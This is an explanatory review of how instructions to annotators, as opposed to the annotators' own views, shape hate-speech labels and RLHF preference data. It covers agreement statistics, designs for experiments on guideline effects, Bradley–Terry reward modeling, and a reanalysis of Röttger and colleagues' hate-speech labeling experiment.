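# Descriptive and prescriptive labeling: what changes when the same pool of annotators gets different instructions

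## Annotators, guidelines and two ways of asking for a label

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples so that a computer model can learn from them. An annotator might read a social media post and mark it as hateful or not hateful, or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Annotators who compare a model's outputs are usually called raters. The guidelines are all the instructions annotators receive, from the question on the screen to a handbook of definitions and examples.

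*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) uses the post "They should lock you up!" as an example. If two annotators are asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and one says yes and the other no, they may both be correct, because each label reports the annotator's own opinion. The same annotators could instead be asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given a written rule that abuse counts only if it targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. The post mentions no group, so the right answer is no, however threatening it sounds. An annotator who again says yes has made a mistake, even though the same label was a sincere opinion under the first question. Khurana and colleagues note that adding a group slur to the end of the sentence would turn it into hate speech.

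Both questions come from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022), which also introduced the names most researchers now use for the two ways of asking. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.

### How labels become a model

A classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, normally needs one target per example, but a group of annotators often supplies several. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes merging these labels into a single "gold standard", for instance by majority vote, as the dominant practice in the field. If three of ten annotators find a comment toxic, a majority vote labels it "not toxic" and the merged data doesn't record the disagreement. Some developers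 keep the proportion instead. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of Google's Perspective API, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, where the same comment would enter the training data with a target of 0.3. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the targets across the whole dataset. Developers can then run the model on comments that nobody has labeled.

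Chatbots call for another kind of label, because a request for advice or a poem has no single correct answer to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and choose between them. From many such choices developers train a preference model, also known as a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

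P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the model gives A a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. For each recorded choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. When A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty.

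Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. For this pair alone, the penalty is smallest when the gap is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, because the formula then predicts A 70% of the time. The gap would be the same whether seven raters had followed a rule that favored A and three had misread it, or the rules had not covered the case and the raters had split by taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues in terms of social choice that pooling many people's comparisons yields one score, which depends on how the developers sampled and combined them, and that there is no neutral "human preference" behind it.

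Some detail is lost even earlier. Lambert explains that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some early projects let raters show how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a plain choice for training.

Raters also work from instructions, which companies that buy preference data settle with their supplier beforehand. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth the way one would treat labels in a mathematical dataset. Preference labels are judgments that people made under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry.

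### Descriptive and prescriptive labeling

Descriptive labeling asks for the annotator's own view. It welcomes differences between annotators, and the dataset that results resembles a very fine-grained opinion survey. Prescriptive labeling asks annotators to put their own views aside and apply one belief, which the creators of the dataset have written into the guidelines. The terms follow their use in linguistics, where descriptive work studies how people speak and prescriptive grammar lays down how they should. (Other researchers have since used "descriptive" for a label that records whether a factual feature is present, which is a different matter.)

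Röttger and colleagues say the choice between descriptive and prescriptive labeling depends on what the data are for, and they do not rank one above the other. A researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech vary needs opinions, while an engineer at a social media company needs labels that follow the company's content policy. Bhandari shows how a single project could use either approach. A team collecting posts about sexual minorities for a moderation tool would write precise rules that take regional hate-speech law into account, and add reference examples for the hard cases. If the same team wanted to record a diversity of opinion, it would define hate loosely and begin its question with "In your opinion".

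The case for descriptive labeling is largely that disagreement between annotators contains useful information. Keeping each annotator's label separate shows which examples people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues cite a study across eight countries in which views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language varied strongly, while people in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. Developers can train models on this disagreement by modeling each annotator separately, grouping annotators with similar views, or using the whole distribution of labels as the target. They can also compare a trained model's decision with that distribution to estimate how many users would accept it. Research based on these ideas is called perspectivism, and Frenda and colleagues place it firmly on the descriptive side.

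Descriptive labeling has the drawbacks of any survey and a few of its own. Dataset creators have to decide which population the annotators represent, and a representative picture of opinion on a single post takes dozens of people, if not hundreds. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues mention gathered labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 examples. With no correct label to check against, it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake. Standard methods are also designed for one label per example, and creators who fall back on a majority vote discard the range of opinion they set out to collect.

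Prescriptive labeling lets the developer control what the model learns. Because the guidelines put the developer's chosen belief in writing, outsiders can also read and object to it. Quality control is laborious but orderly, since a disagreement between annotators means that either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need fixing.

Prescriptive guidelines are hard to write. Their writers need to know the subject and the data, and must decide whose beliefs to include, a decision in which marginalized people may have no part. Annotators then need training and time to look things up. Röttger and colleagues point to 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Guidelines can also go out of date. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) observe in *Web(er) of Hate* that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so a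 label that applied a platform's rules correctly one year may be wrong under the next year's rules.

No guidelines settle every possible post, and this is the difficulty that matters most for where a model's values come from. Where the guidelines leave a gap, annotators have only their own judgment to go on. Röttger and colleagues add that implicit biases may persist even where a rule does apply.

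Researchers disagree about how far good rules can remove the individual annotator's influence on labels. Bhandari holds that a precise codebook minimizes subjectivity, so a project can hire annotators regardless of background. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work, because they expect some subjectivity to remain. These recommendations rest on different guesses about how much room for judgment a good codebook leaves, which experiments can test.

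### What dataset creators have done in practice

Röttger and colleagues argued that most dataset creators had followed neither paradigm. The creators knew that annotators differ but seldom managed those differences. Their labels ended up in "an undesirable middle ground", neither showing an interpretable range of beliefs nor consistently reflecting one belief.

To illustrate, they ranked 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse from most descriptive to most prescriptive, based on what the creators had published. They judged three to be very descriptive, one moderately descriptive, three moderately prescriptive and two very prescriptive. The other two fitted neither paradigm. A toxicity dataset that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021 is at the descriptive end. Its prompts clearly encourage subjective answers, and five annotators labeled each entry. At the prescriptive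 end, Vidgen and colleagues, also in 2021, gave their annotators fine-grained definitions and very detailed guidelines, and resolved disagreements in group discussions led by experts. A 2016 hate speech dataset by Talat and Hovy is one of the two that fit neither paradigm. Its annotators worked from 11 criteria, a prescriptive feature, but one criterion was whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, and each annotator had to decide what counts as problematic.

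Two datasets out of 11 may be thin support for a criticism of most of the field, especially since the sample is small and Röttger and colleagues chose it selectively. But their ranking provides further evidence, because they found no explicit statement in any of the four datasets on the descriptive side that the creators wanted subjective answers. They had to infer this from the prompts and procedures, as any later user of the data would.

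Khurana and colleagues reviewed the English datasets in a public catalogue of hate speech data and found that most exist to train a classifier that gives a definite verdict on each message. Such a classifier needs consistent, prescriptive labels, but many of the datasets use definitions that allow unintended subjectivity. Wang and colleagues examined 135 datasets in 36 languages. For 23 of them (17%), the creators report no definition of hate speech, for 71 they adopted an earlier definition, and for 41 they stated their own. Annotators may have seen a definition that the paper omits, but later users cannot know this, so they cannot tell which question the annotators were answering.

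Khurana and colleagues are more accepting of datasets that mix descriptive and prescriptive labeling than Röttger and colleagues are. They propose defining hate speech by five parts: the target groups, the social standing of those groups, the speaker, the type of negative reference, and the possible consequences. Dataset creators decide whether to fix each part or leave it open. A project might fix everything except the target groups, to learn which groups annotators regard as targets. On this view, a dataset can combine fixed rules with annotators' opinions without harm, as long as its creators have decided where they want opinion and have said so.

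### Measuring agreement

The usual check on a set of labels is inter-annotator agreement. Its simplest form is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which annotators give the same label. This can flatter a dataset, because two people who click at random will also agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one label is rare. Chance-corrected measures subtract that part. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

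kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Imagine two annotators who label two sets of 100 posts:

| | Set with few hateful posts | Evenly divided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hateful | 2 | 42 |
| Only the first annotator says hateful | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second annotator says hateful | 8 | 8 |
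| Both say not hateful | 82 | 42 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the set with few hateful posts, each annotator marks 10 posts in 100 as hateful. Two annotators clicking at random at that rate would agree on "hateful" for 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and on "not hateful" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), or 82% in total. The annotators' actual agreement of 84% is barely higher than that, whereas in the evenly divided set the same 84% is far above chance.

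Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. When three of ten people call a comment toxic, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with missing labels and rating scales.

What a low value means depends on the question the annotators answered. Under prescriptive labeling there is supposed to be one right label for each post, so a kappa of 0.2 is a fault that someone needs to find, in the annotators' work or in the guidelines. Under descriptive labeling the same 0.2 may be the main result of the exercise: people hold different beliefs about these posts. Röttger and colleagues hold that agreement statistics can then at best measure how subjective a task is, and say nothing about the quality of the data. (When they tried both approaches on random groups from one pool of annotators, the group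 with detailed rules agreed far more.)

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Black-Box Labels* that a low kappa or alpha fits annotator error, real subjectivity and underspecified guidelines equally well. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) distinguish more possible causes. An annotator may have ignored the instructions (error), or the instructions may not settle the case (ambiguity). The post may contain too little information for anyone to decide (impossibility). The label may depend on the annotator's values or beliefs (subjectivity), or the annotator may be the wrong kind for the purpose, such as an AI system standing in for people whose preferences the project wants to learn (identity).

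Confusing these sources can cost annotators their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the likelier cause was an ambiguous or impossible task. One remedy is to give the same person the same post again some weeks later, because someone with a settled opinion should choose the same label again, while a random slip should not recur. A study that Harvey and colleagues cite found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of NLP research report such a check.

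High agreement can also mislead. Annotators may agree because they all misread the concept in the same way, or because they bring the same assumption to a vague instruction. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat agreement as evidence that a measurement is repeatable, not that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Someone tracing a model's values can't tell from agreement alone whether ten raters who prefer the same answer are following a rule or have similar tastes.

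### Guidelines or people

Suppose a preference model scores cautious answers about vaccines above blunt ones. It could have learned this because every rater followed a guideline to prefer cautious answers, or because the raters were cautious people who had no instruction on the subject. The training data, a list of chosen and rejected answers, would look the same in both cases.

Companies revise their guidelines, and revisions on contested subjects attract attention. In September 2025 Politico reported that the guidelines for annotators working on Apple's AI system had changed soon after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. According to MobileSyrup (2025), the report compared an earlier version with one from 2025, which called for more care over subjects such as diversity programs, elections and vaccines. Apple disputes this account, according to the headline of 9to5Mac's *Apple denies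 Politico report on AI guideline changes*. If the report is right and the workforce stayed much the same, a later shift in the model's answers on those subjects would suggest that the new guidelines were the cause. If a company kept its guidelines but moved the work to a contractor in another country, the likely cause of a shift would be the change of annotators. Outsiders can rarely make either comparison. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

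Lambert also lists as an open question in the field whether professional crowdworkers who have been told to follow a set of preferences "follow the instructions or their innate values". This also leaves open whether the values in the output of a model trained on their choices came from the guidelines or from the annotators. The answer may differ from label to label. A conservative and a liberal annotator should give the same label when a rule settles the case and both follow it, but when no rule does, each has to decide, and their attitudes will probably influence the label.

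## What changing the instructions for one pool of annotators can show

Two annotators who label a post differently may hold different views, or they may have read different instructions. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the instructions for the same pool of annotators.

Statisticians describe such experiments with potential outcomes, the results each person would produce under each condition, including conditions the person never meets. Write Y_ij(g) for the label that annotator i would give item j under guideline g, with 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful". Replacing guideline g with guideline h then changes this one label by

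Y_ij(h) − Y_ij(g).

Nobody can observe the labels that one annotator would give under two different guidelines at the same moment. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) treats this as a missing-data problem, which researchers get around by comparing averages over many people. The comparison is always between two guidelines, because even "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" is an instruction. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of replacing one guideline with another, but it has no guideline-free label to use as a baseline.

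### Three quantities

Suppose raters compare two replies to the same prompt, one blunter than the other. Half of them belong to group A and half to group B, which differ in how much they like blunt talk. An opinion instruction asks which reply they personally prefer, while a rule spells out when a blunt reply is better. These are invented shares of raters who pick the blunter reply:

| | Opinion instruction | Rule |
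|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 50% | 34% |
| Evenly mixed pool | 35% | 32% |
| Gap between groups | 30 points | 4 points |

The shift is the change in the average label when the guideline changes, here a fall of 3 points. To estimate it, a researcher needs labels for the same items under both guidelines, from comparable people. One label per item under each guideline is sufficient if there are enough items and annotators. The researcher doesn't need to know anything about the annotators' views.

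The spread is how much annotators differ from each other under a single guideline. One measure is the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree, which is 54.5% under the opinion instruction (0.35² + 0.65²) and 56.5% under the rule. Measuring spread takes several annotators per item. Showing some items to the same person twice also helps, because part of the disagreement between people comes from each person labeling inconsistently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, one annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and another on 67 of 80. If people change roughly one label in five when they see an item again, two people with identical views will often disagree too.

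The attitude effect, the gap between groups with different attitudes, falls from 30 points to 4. Estimating that change requires a measure of each annotator's attitude under both guidelines and many annotators from each group. Even with groups of equal size, estimating the change in the gap takes about four times as many annotators as estimating the shift with the same margin of error, because it compares four averages from smaller sets of people.

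Agreement is a poor measure of the attitude effect. In the example, the gap nearly disappears, yet agreement rises by only two percentage points. Even under the opinion instruction, the gap between the groups accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in labels, and the rest comes from disagreement within each group. Real labels seem to follow a similar pattern. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to particular texts, more than from the annotators' measured characteristics or the texts alone. Very high agreement does limit the gap, however. If 95% of a pool split evenly between the two groups give the same label, the groups can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

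### Giving the same people both instructions

The most direct way to keep the pool the same is to have every annotator label under both sets of instructions. Each person's labels under one set are then compared with their own labels under the other, so stable differences between people don't affect the comparison.

Giving each annotator both sets of instructions can greatly reduce the number of annotators a study needs. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reanalyzes a survey in which 453 people rated their support for government spending twice, once when it was called "welfare" and once when it was called "assistance to the poor". The standard error of the wording effect was 0.033 points on a three-point scale using both answers, and 0.070 using only each person's first answer. Matching the smaller error with one answer per person would take more than four times as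 many people.

Only this design shows how many individuals change their label. List puts the reason in a formula for the variance of the individual effects:

Var[Y(h) − Y(g)] = Var[Y(h)] + Var[Y(g)] − 2 Cov[Y(h), Y(g)].

If a separate group of raters answers under each guideline, we can estimate the two variances but not the covariance, which depends on how the same person answers under both. In the example, separate groups would show 35% and 32%. Those figures are consistent with 3% of raters switching their answers, but also with 67% switching and most of the switches canceling out. Knowing which raters belong to group A and which to group B raises the minimum to 13%, since at least 10% of group A and 16% of group B must have switched.

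The drawback is carryover, where the first instruction affects labels under the second. List describes a 2005 experiment by Gneezy about a car salesman whose lie costs the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who read only the $250 version, 36% called that lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both versions. Annotators seem just as prone to making comparisons. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving a text a lower subjectivity score when it followed a run of very subjective ones.

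Randomizing the order of the instructions removes carryover only if it is equally strong in both directions. Liu and Zhang show that otherwise the combined estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryover effects. Suppose a rule lowers the share of posts labeled hateful by 20 points. Annotators who start with their opinions apply the rule normally afterward, but those who start with the rule still partly follow it when asked for their opinion, which lowers the share they label hateful in the second round by 10 points. The first round correctly shows a 20-point effect, but the second shows a 10-point effect, so the average is 15. Carryover between opinions and rules is probably lopsided in this way, since a rule is easier to learn than to forget. If so, studies that give the same people both instructions will tend to understate the effect of guidelines.

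Researchers can test for unequal carryover, but the test is weak. Liu and Zhang lowered the second answers of one half of the welfare sample by 0.20 points, about 70% of the wording effect, and the standard test did not detect it. They recommend that researchers argue from the subject matter that carryover is balanced, and report how large an imbalance would overturn the result. If the order was random, researchers can also fall back on the first round alone, which is a valid experiment with separate groups.

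Comparing the same annotators at different times also causes problems. List's conditions for same-person designs include that everyone stays to the end and that nothing besides the change being tested alters the answers between rounds. In the study of writing style, one annotator marked 5.6% of a set of recent examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labeled on another day. If the guideline had changed between those batches, a researcher might have attributed the whole increase to the new guideline.

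### Assigning people to instructions at random

Random assignment avoids carryover because each annotator sees only one guideline. In their hate-speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of a labeling task with identical definitions, and found no meaningful demographic imbalance between the groups.

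Random assignment balances the groups only on average, and small groups are more likely to be uneven. If the pool is half A and half B, a random group of 20 contains at least 13 members of either A or B about one time in four. Under the opinion instruction, having 13 raters from B would raise the expected share choosing the blunter reply from 35% to 39.5%, a larger change than the rule makes. With 180 people in each group, as in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, these chance differences would typically move the share by about one percentage point.

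Several things can spoil the comparison after annotators are assigned their instructions. A long rulebook may drive impatient annotators away, leaving a group that is no longer comparable with the one that got the short question. If some annotators don't read the rules, the experiment measures the effect of handing out a guideline, which can be much smaller than the effect of following it. List also warns against treatments that come in several versions. If one trainer explains the rules and another introduces the opinion question, differences in their teaching become part of the measured effect.

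Some fields have had few comparisons of this type, even basic ones. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no study that isolated the effect of a definition while keeping the articles, interface and annotators the same.

### Returning to the same platform

The weakest way to keep a pool of annotators constant is to use the same vendor or platform before and after changing the guidelines, because the people working there may change. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) studied Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*. They estimated that half of the workers a typical laboratory can reach leave and are replaced in about seven months.

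Sometimes the change is much faster. On July 24, 2021, a TikTok video recommended Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, as a way to earn extra money. In the company's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) reports about 30,000 new sign-ups, mostly from women in their twenties. Women had previously given about half of the responses on the platform. According to Futurism's *Side Hustle*, a co-founder said their share peaked at 75% for a few days.

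If group B's share of the rater pool rose from 50% to 75% in the same way, the share choosing the blunter reply under the opinion instruction would go from 35% to 42.5%. That 7.5-point rise is more than twice the guideline effect, with no change in the guideline. Prolific responded to its surge with a filter that let researchers recruit only people who had joined earlier, but a researcher has to notice the problem before using the filter. Running both guidelines in the same week with random assignment is safer, but outsiders can't do that when a company revises its guidelines.

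### The same rule in different pools

Even a perfect experiment measures a guideline's effect only in the pool tested. In the evenly mixed pool, the rule lowers the share choosing the blunter reply from 35% to 32%. In a pool that is 90% group A, it raises the share from 23% to 30.4%, because most of the raters were initially more averse to bluntness than the rule calls for. In a pool that is 90% group B, it lowers the share from 47% to 33.6%.

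If about 62% of the pool is in group A, the average doesn't move. A researcher who tested the rule on that pool and looked only at the average shift would conclude that the rule did nothing, although it moved group A by 10 points one way and group B by 16 points the other.

A report of the rule's effect is incomplete without a description of the annotators. Researchers who know each group's results can recalculate the effect for a pool with a different mix of groups, provided that the groups capture the differences among annotators that influence the effect. This is one reason to run experiments that test each set of guidelines with each group of annotators.

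The shares are much closer across the three pools under the rule (30.4%, 32% and 33.6%) than under the opinion instruction (23%, 35% and 47%). A developer who changes contractors will therefore see labels change less if raters work from the rule. That stability is a better sign of what the rule contributes than how much a pool's share shifts when its instructions change.

### What the preference model registers

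A preference model learns from choices like these through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability P of preferring one reply is a logistic function of the difference in scores. If d is the blunter reply's score minus the gentler reply's score, turning the formula around gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines P as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the reply. In the evenly mixed pool, P is 0.35 under the opinion instruction, so the model learns a score difference of about −0.62. Under the rule, P is 0.32 and the difference is about −0.75. If the developer merged equal numbers of labels from both instructions, the model would learn a difference of about −0.69.

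These scores show a mild preference for the gentler reply, slightly stronger under the rule than under the opinion instruction. They don't show that under the opinion instruction the preference came almost entirely from group A, while group B was evenly divided, or that under the rule both groups favored the gentler reply to nearly the same degree. Models trained separately on each group would show this, with score differences of −1.39 for A and 0 for B under the opinion instruction, and −0.85 for A and −0.66 for B under the rule.

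The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula by assuming that annotators' personal biases follow a standard logistic distribution, which has a single peak. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input. This includes both the annotator's identity and the instructions they followed.

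Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply, and they tested it on a real preference dataset that combined two sets of instructions. An unusually wide range suggests that the data lack some information that affected the ratings. The range alone doesn't show the cause, because differences in either the raters' tastes or their instructions could produce it.

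Small differences in score can still matter later. In the idealized form of the training that follows, the chatbot's original probability of giving a reply is multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training pushes toward high scores. Take a chatbot that initially gives the two replies equally often, and set β to 5:

| Pool | Score difference, opinion | Score difference, rule | Blunter reply after training, opinion | Blunter reply after training, rule |
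|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group A | −1.21 | −0.83 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Evenly mixed | −0.62 | −0.75 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% group B | −0.12 | −0.68 | 35% | 3.2% |

When most raters are from group B, the chatbot is blunt about a third of the time under one instruction and hardly ever under the other. In the evenly mixed pool, it is rarely blunt under either instruction.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote before training, which discards how the raters split. In all six combinations of pool and instruction, the majority prefers the gentler reply, so with enough raters a majority vote would produce identical training data for all six.

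### Who wrote the guidelines, and who kept the records

If an experiment shows that a preference for gentle replies comes from the rule, the question becomes how far the model has learned the values of the people who wrote the rule, rather than those of the raters. The same holds for Constitutional AI, which trains a chatbot on a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list itself comes from combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

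Annotators can also influence the rules. When they disagree under a prescriptive guideline, the people who wrote it are supposed to clarify it, and they may do so by adopting the reading that most annotators already favored. The next group then follows a rule that began as the previous group's judgment. Researchers who compare the old and new versions would attribute the whole change in labels to the guideline, even though annotators helped shape it.

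Attribution also depends on records of which version of the instructions each label came from, who gave the label, and, for the attitude effect, something about that person's views. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers publish this kind of information. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences and in a journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

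The papers say how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but report training for only 18.7%. For 34.1% the guidelines are available in enough detail for someone to repeat the work. Reporting has improved since the early years, though from a very low base for annotators' age, gender and political orientation:

| Share of tasks for which papers report | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
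| Reusable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% (1 task) | 0.7% (14 tasks) |

The figure for guidelines is among the less certain ones. Two people who checked the same papers by hand agreed on whether usable guidelines were available in only 66% of cases, and the language model matched their final verdict in 72%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that their keyword search favored papers that emphasize annotation, so the true rates may be lower. Researchers may also have collected details that they didn't report.

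Papers report annotators' political orientation for 15 tasks in eight years, and no plausible error would change that number enough to matter. Even when it is reported, a summary such as "60% of annotators were liberal" is not enough to calculate how annotators' attitudes affect their labels. That calculation requires a file linking every label to the person who gave it and the guideline they were given.

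## Personal opinion or written rules: the hate-speech experiments

Röttger and colleagues compared opinion questions with written rules in a small experiment that came close to changing only the instructions. Sixty UK-based adults recruited through Mechanical Turk labeled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful, and were paid at least £16 an hour. They were randomly assigned to three groups, each with ten men and ten women, so men and women were presumably randomized separately.

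### Three prompts for the same tweets

Every prompt began by asking annotators to imagine coming across the post on social media. The opinion group then read "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Their prompt told them to give their own opinions and disregard whether other people would find the post hateful.

Annotators in the rules group answered the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" They were told to make "objective judgments" and disregard their personal feelings, and their prompt linked to detailed guidelines.

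The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria but had only a one-sentence rule instead of guidelines. Under that rule, hate speech must be abusive and must target either a protected group or people because they belong to one.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 | about 20% |
| Detailed rules | 93.7% | 0.78 | about 17% |
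| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | about 20% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, as explained below. In a group of 20, agreement of 74% is roughly what three dissenters on every tweet would produce. One dissenter on every tweet would produce 90%, and the rules group's agreement was higher than that. The difference in agreement between the opinion and rules groups is far too large to be due to sampling chance (p < 0.001).

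The short-definition group makes it possible to tell whether the rules group agreed because it had detailed guidelines or simply because it was asked about criteria instead of feelings. People in the short-definition group were also asked about criteria, but with only a one-sentence definition they agreed no more than people who gave their opinions. Röttger and colleagues add that the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, though they give no statistic for this. They infer that annotators with little instruction tend to apply their own views, which makes sense because the short definition leaves each annotator to decide what counts as abusive and which groups are protected.

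Röttger and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the prompt they gave the short-definition group. In the main text, they say it was the same prompt the rules group received, but the version in their appendix lacks the sentence asking for objective judgments. If the appendix is right, the experiment can't separate the effect of asking for objectivity from the effect of the guidelines, because the rules group received both. A single sentence is unlikely to account for a rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but it could have contributed.

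### Agreement rose, but the average label may have hardly moved

Röttger and colleagues report how much each group agreed, but not what share of labels were "hateful". The kappa formula allows a partial reconstruction. If the rarer label makes up a share p of all labels, the agreement expected by chance is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Substituting this into the formula for kappa and rearranging gives

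2p(1 − p) = (1 − observed agreement) / (1 − kappa).

For the opinion group, the right-hand side is 0.261 / 0.80 = 0.326, so p is about 20%. For the rules group, it is 0.063 / 0.22 = 0.285, so p is about 17%. Rounding in the published kappas could change these shares by about half a percentage point.

If "hateful" was the rarer label in both groups, the detailed rules lowered its share by only about three points while agreement rose by 20. Agreement can change even when the share of "hateful" labels stays the same. Suppose that share is 20%. If four of the 20 annotators flag each tweet, agreement is 66%. If all 20 flag the same 40 tweets and none of the other 160, agreement is 100%. A classifier trained on the first set of labels could learn almost nothing about which tweets are hateful.

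The formula gives the same answer whether 20% or 80% of the labels are "hateful", so it can't be used to tell which label was rarer. The rules could in principle have reversed the balance, from 20% hateful to 83%, or the other way around. Röttger and colleagues released the individual labels, and counting them would show which label was rarer under each set of instructions.

A change in agreement would also affect a preference model. If raters chose between two chatbot answers and split 17 to 3, the Bradley–Terry formula would score the preferred answer about 1.7 points higher, while a 19-to-1 split would widen the gap to about 2.9 points. Rules that make raters agree more can therefore increase the difference between a model's scores for two answers without changing which one scores higher.

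### Carelessness and the choice of tweets

Röttger and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the opinion group to varied beliefs. Careless work, a familiar problem on crowdsourcing platforms, might explain it instead. If six people in a group of 20 clicked at random and the other 14 all chose the same label, agreement would also be about 74%.

The rules group makes this explanation less likely. Its members agreed too often for more than one or two of them to have been clicking at random, and random assignment would rarely put about six such people in each of the other groups and so few in this one. The explanation could still hold if careless annotators quit when they saw the long guidelines. Annotators could withdraw at any point, and Röttger and colleagues don't say how many did.

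*Consistency is Key* (2023) found in four language tasks that even careful annotators can label the same item differently the second time. Nobody in the Röttger experiment labeled a tweet twice, so the experiment can't rule out that some of the disagreement in the opinion group came from people who had no settled opinion. In the other group, the rules may have helped by giving such people a basis for deciding.

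The choice of tweets also affects the size of the result. Röttger and colleagues took 200 tweets from a corpus that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. To encourage disagreement, they selected only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one. The majority had labeled half of them hateful. Röttger and colleagues note elsewhere that annotators can agree very well on clear cases even with minimal guidelines. Detailed rules would therefore have less disagreement to remove in an ordinary stream of posts, where most are plainly harmless.

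The original annotators had also worked from a brief definition that, as Khurana and colleagues point out, did not say which groups could be targets. Some of them may have disagreed because they lacked a rule, not because the tweet was hard to judge. If so, selecting tweets on which they had split would favor cases that better guidelines can settle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rules can settle contested posts, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they will.

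### Did the annotators follow the rules?

The rules group's high agreement doesn't prove that its members applied the guidelines correctly, since they may have misread them in the same way. Röttger and colleagues don't report comparing the group's labels with labels from the people who wrote the guidelines.

According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on for each example, so most projects can't check which rule led to which label. The paper identifies one exception, a 2023 project on antisemitism by Jikeli and colleagues, which required annotators to specify the guideline that applied. Even with this requirement, annotators may choose a label first and then look for a guideline to support it.

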